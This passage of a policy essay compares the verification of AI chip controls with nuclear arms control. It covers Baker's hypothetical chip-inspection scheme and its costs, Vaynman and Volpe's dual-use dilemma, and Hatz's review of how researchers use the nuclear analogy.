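The United States can enforce chip controls more strictly than the NSG can enforce its guidelines, because American law binds the companies directly. But the NSG's suppliers had a common interest. Although the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the congressional Select Committee on the CCP says the new rule will "help protect America's lead in the AI race", a goal China has no reason to support.

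Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that draws the same lesson from nuclear history. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that governments will agree on comparable limits for AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

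Buyers of AI chips also get less than members of the NPT, who accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. One proposal in Hatz's review, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would offer a similar bargain. Participating states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to states that stayed out. That would give buyers a reason to accept obligations, but the United States would have to share some of the advantage that its current controls are meant to protect.

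### Baker's plan for checking a chip inventory

Baker examined how inspectors could verify such obligations with methods governments have already accepted in nuclear arms control. He worked out the details to show that a reliable system was possible, not to recommend it.

Under Baker's hypothetical treaty, each state would tell an international organisation the location, type and identification number of each of its cutting-edge AI chips. It would also declare the machines that make the chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in declared factories, data centres and storage sites, at sites for destroying old chips, or in transit between these places. Each chip would need certain built-in features, so inspectors would also check for tampering.

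The checks would start at the factory, where instruments on the machines would count the chips produced and monitors at the exits would look for undeclared shipments. Inspectors would also compare the factory's purchases of materials with its declared output. Cameras and satellite trackers would follow chips in transit, and inspectors would watch old chips being destroyed.

At a data centre, inspectors would pick identification numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips. They would also count the chips in the server rooms, to find any extra ones the operator had hidden there, and compare the building with its declared design to look for secret rooms. Someone would watch the doors during the visit so that staff could not move chips from unsearched rooms into searched ones.

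Baker's plan for finding undeclared data centres and factories relies on satellites, informants, suppliers' sales records and the right to inspect suspicious sites. He counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering. The supply-chain monitoring in the 2015 agreement with Iran worked on the same principle.

The first inventory would have to include chips that manufacturers sold before anyone tracked them, and a state could leave some of these out. Sales records would help inspectors reconstruct the total, as operating records did in South Africa. The problem would also fade with time, because chips lose their value within years, while plutonium stays dangerous for millennia.

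The search for undeclared sites would also depend on governments' intelligence services. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found that the agency's ordinary procedures were not the main prompt in any of them. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only prompt in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq inspectors had exceptional powers from the Security Council. An agency for chips would probably need American and Chinese intelligence, and each country would suspect the other's tips.

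### What inspections would cost

Baker compared the direct cost of chip inspections with what states already accept from the IAEA. He calls his figures back-of-the-envelope calculations.

| Measure, per year | IAEA | Chip inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of site visits | about 2,900 inspections | 100 to 1,000 large data centres, only some with AI chips |
| Items examined | about 140,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
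| World output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The estimate of items assumes a world with 2.5 billion suitable chips, far more than existed when Baker wrote. It also assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching it. With only 20 million chips in the world, about 4,600 checks a year would give the same chance of catching a violation involving 10,000 of them.

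The estimate is much more sensitive to the size of the violation. If the forbidden work took 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, inspectors would need ten times as many checks, or about 5.8 million a year in Baker's scenario of 2.5 billion chips. Since the computing needed for a given result keeps falling, the cost of inspections would rise unless the treaty covered only the largest projects. The estimate also leaves out the cost of designing and building the security features.

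### What the nuclear record shows

Baker examined how nuclear verification had performed under nonproliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. His most encouraging finding is that, in each group, the strongest widely adopted system had no known major failure. For nonproliferation, that system was comprehensive safeguards with an Additional Protocol. Weaker predecessors did fail, most seriously when the IAEA's earlier safeguards missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

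This record is good but short. Only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the strongest systems, and any undetected violations would not appear in the record. Detection could also be slow. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces, though Baker thinks the accusation probably came before the missile gave Russia much of an advantage.

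The finding also applies only while a state stays in the system. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, during its invasion of Ukraine. A state could likewise leave a chip agreement and use its chips for forbidden work the same day.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system for chips, one that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

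### From counting chips to checking their work

Even a perfect inventory would not show whether the chips were doing AI research. Baker accepts that accounting for chips would be helpful but not sufficient. He builds on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who could check that it led to the saved weights.

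That approach suits a rule about large training runs, which was Baker's subject, but automated research would be harder to recognise. Much of it consists of small experiments and of AI models reading, reasoning and writing code, and those models run in the same way as models that serve customers. For example, a model fixing a paying client's training software does almost the same computation as one fixing its own developer's.

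In 2025 Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. The human sources may matter most for automated research, because employees know a project's purpose, which a monitoring device may not reveal.

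METR's study of Anthropic relied far more on interviews and confidential data than on chip counts. An international inspector would need similar access, and the company's home government would have to agree to it.

### When states tolerate inspectors

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that whether governments will accept an arms agreement depends partly on the technology. An agreement needs enough openness to catch cheats, but too much would reveal secrets that an enemy could exploit. Two features of a technology determine how severe this dilemma is.

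*Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it between the two. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector checking one thing will learn about many others.

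Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of these technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases in total.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
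| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: agreements possible with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspections. Satellites, by contrast, became more versatile, which made it harder to tell a spacecraft that could repair a satellite from one that could destroy it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1979 the same two governments signed a missile treaty but made little progress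 on satellites, so bad relations alone do not explain the difference.

Nuclear technology scores low on both features. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear facilities are isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit reveals little about either. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but not that they would expose the country's wider defences. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

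Vaynman and Volpe recognise that inspection data could help an enemy choose nuclear targets, but they treat the danger as modest. Iran, however, has feared that inspectors' findings would reach its attackers.

They expect AI to fall in what they call the "dead zone", the group of technologies that are hard to distinguish and widely used. An inspector would need to look deep inside an AI system to tell what it was for, and might then learn about weapons, intelligence work and valuable commercial products. Their dataset leaves out components, but an appendix gives example ratings for some of them. There, they rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used.

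This is only a forecast. Vaynman and Volpe rated the cases themselves, and just five fall in the dead zone. They also caution that counting semiconductors as evidence would overstate their argument, because states have had little reason to limit them. If governments came to fear automated research as much as they feared nuclear war, they might accept risks that they now refuse.

A treaty could also avoid part of the problem by limiting the size of data centres instead of their purpose. If it banned any data centre above a certain size unless inspectors were present, inspectors would not have to judge what an undeclared one was for. The American consultants took the same approach in 1946 when they proposed making every national uranium mine illegal. But such a limit would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses large data centres, so it would cost the economy far more than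 the ban on uranium mines.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but they admit that governments could then respond only after the damage is done. This might work for cyberattacks, whose victims can see the effects. Outsiders can see much less of research until someone uses the results.

### Does nuclear technology have a clear civilian side?

Many writers think AI is harder to control than nuclear technology because it lacks a clear line between civilian and military use. Klyman and Piliero write of a "sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programs, which has no analogue for AI". They point out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe, however, rate civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish by every measure.

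The two pairs of writers disagree mostly because one is looking at the materials, which are easy to tell apart, and the other at the plants, which are not. Klyman and Piliero go too far when they say that separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose, because Japan has separated tonnes of it for reactor fuel.

Chip controls can't rely on even the kind of distinction that nuclear controls draw between materials, because the same chips can serve customers and run AI research. The American rule of November 2026 tries to distinguish by use, exempting systems that recommend products or posts. But a data centre has to find out what its Chinese customer is actually running, and the exemption gives the customer a reason to lie.

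Separability is therefore the property that chips most clearly lack. Inspectors can at least test what an enrichment plant produces, but in a data centre they would have to read the work itself.

### Auditors inside AI companies

Some proposals would give auditors that kind of access. Hatz describes several modelled on the regulation of nuclear power and aviation, with oversight from development to deployment. In some, private firms would audit a company's management and security under public supervision, while a public body would run the most safety-critical tests on the company's models.

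Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about rival states, so it is a weaker objection to these domestic schemes. An American auditor who inspects an American company does not reveal its secrets to China. Commercial rivalry causes a milder version of this problem, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

The difficulty returns when a foreign government has to rely on the result. China would have little reason to trust an American auditor's word that American companies were keeping to a limit, and the United States would not trust a Chinese auditor's word about Chinese companies. Baker hopes that new technical methods could let inspectors confirm compliance without seeing the underlying data or software. Such methods, if they worked, would remove much of the conflict between detection and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Baker also notes that states have disclosed very sensitive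 facts before, including the locations of American and Soviet nuclear weapon bases.

### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of these also stress the idea's limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, and governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules.

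Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful when the technologies differ. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states, and examples of failed approaches to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

That is a fair account of how researchers use the comparison, but the comparison can hardly fail if a policy that fits AI counts as a lesson and one that does not fit counts as a warning. Hatz also selected works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so the review provides little evidence about whether another precedent, such as aviation or biological weapons, would be more useful. The comparison is most informative when it leads to a testable claim, such as Baker's estimate of inspection costs or Vaynman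 and Volpe's prediction that states will refuse to let inspectors see enough.
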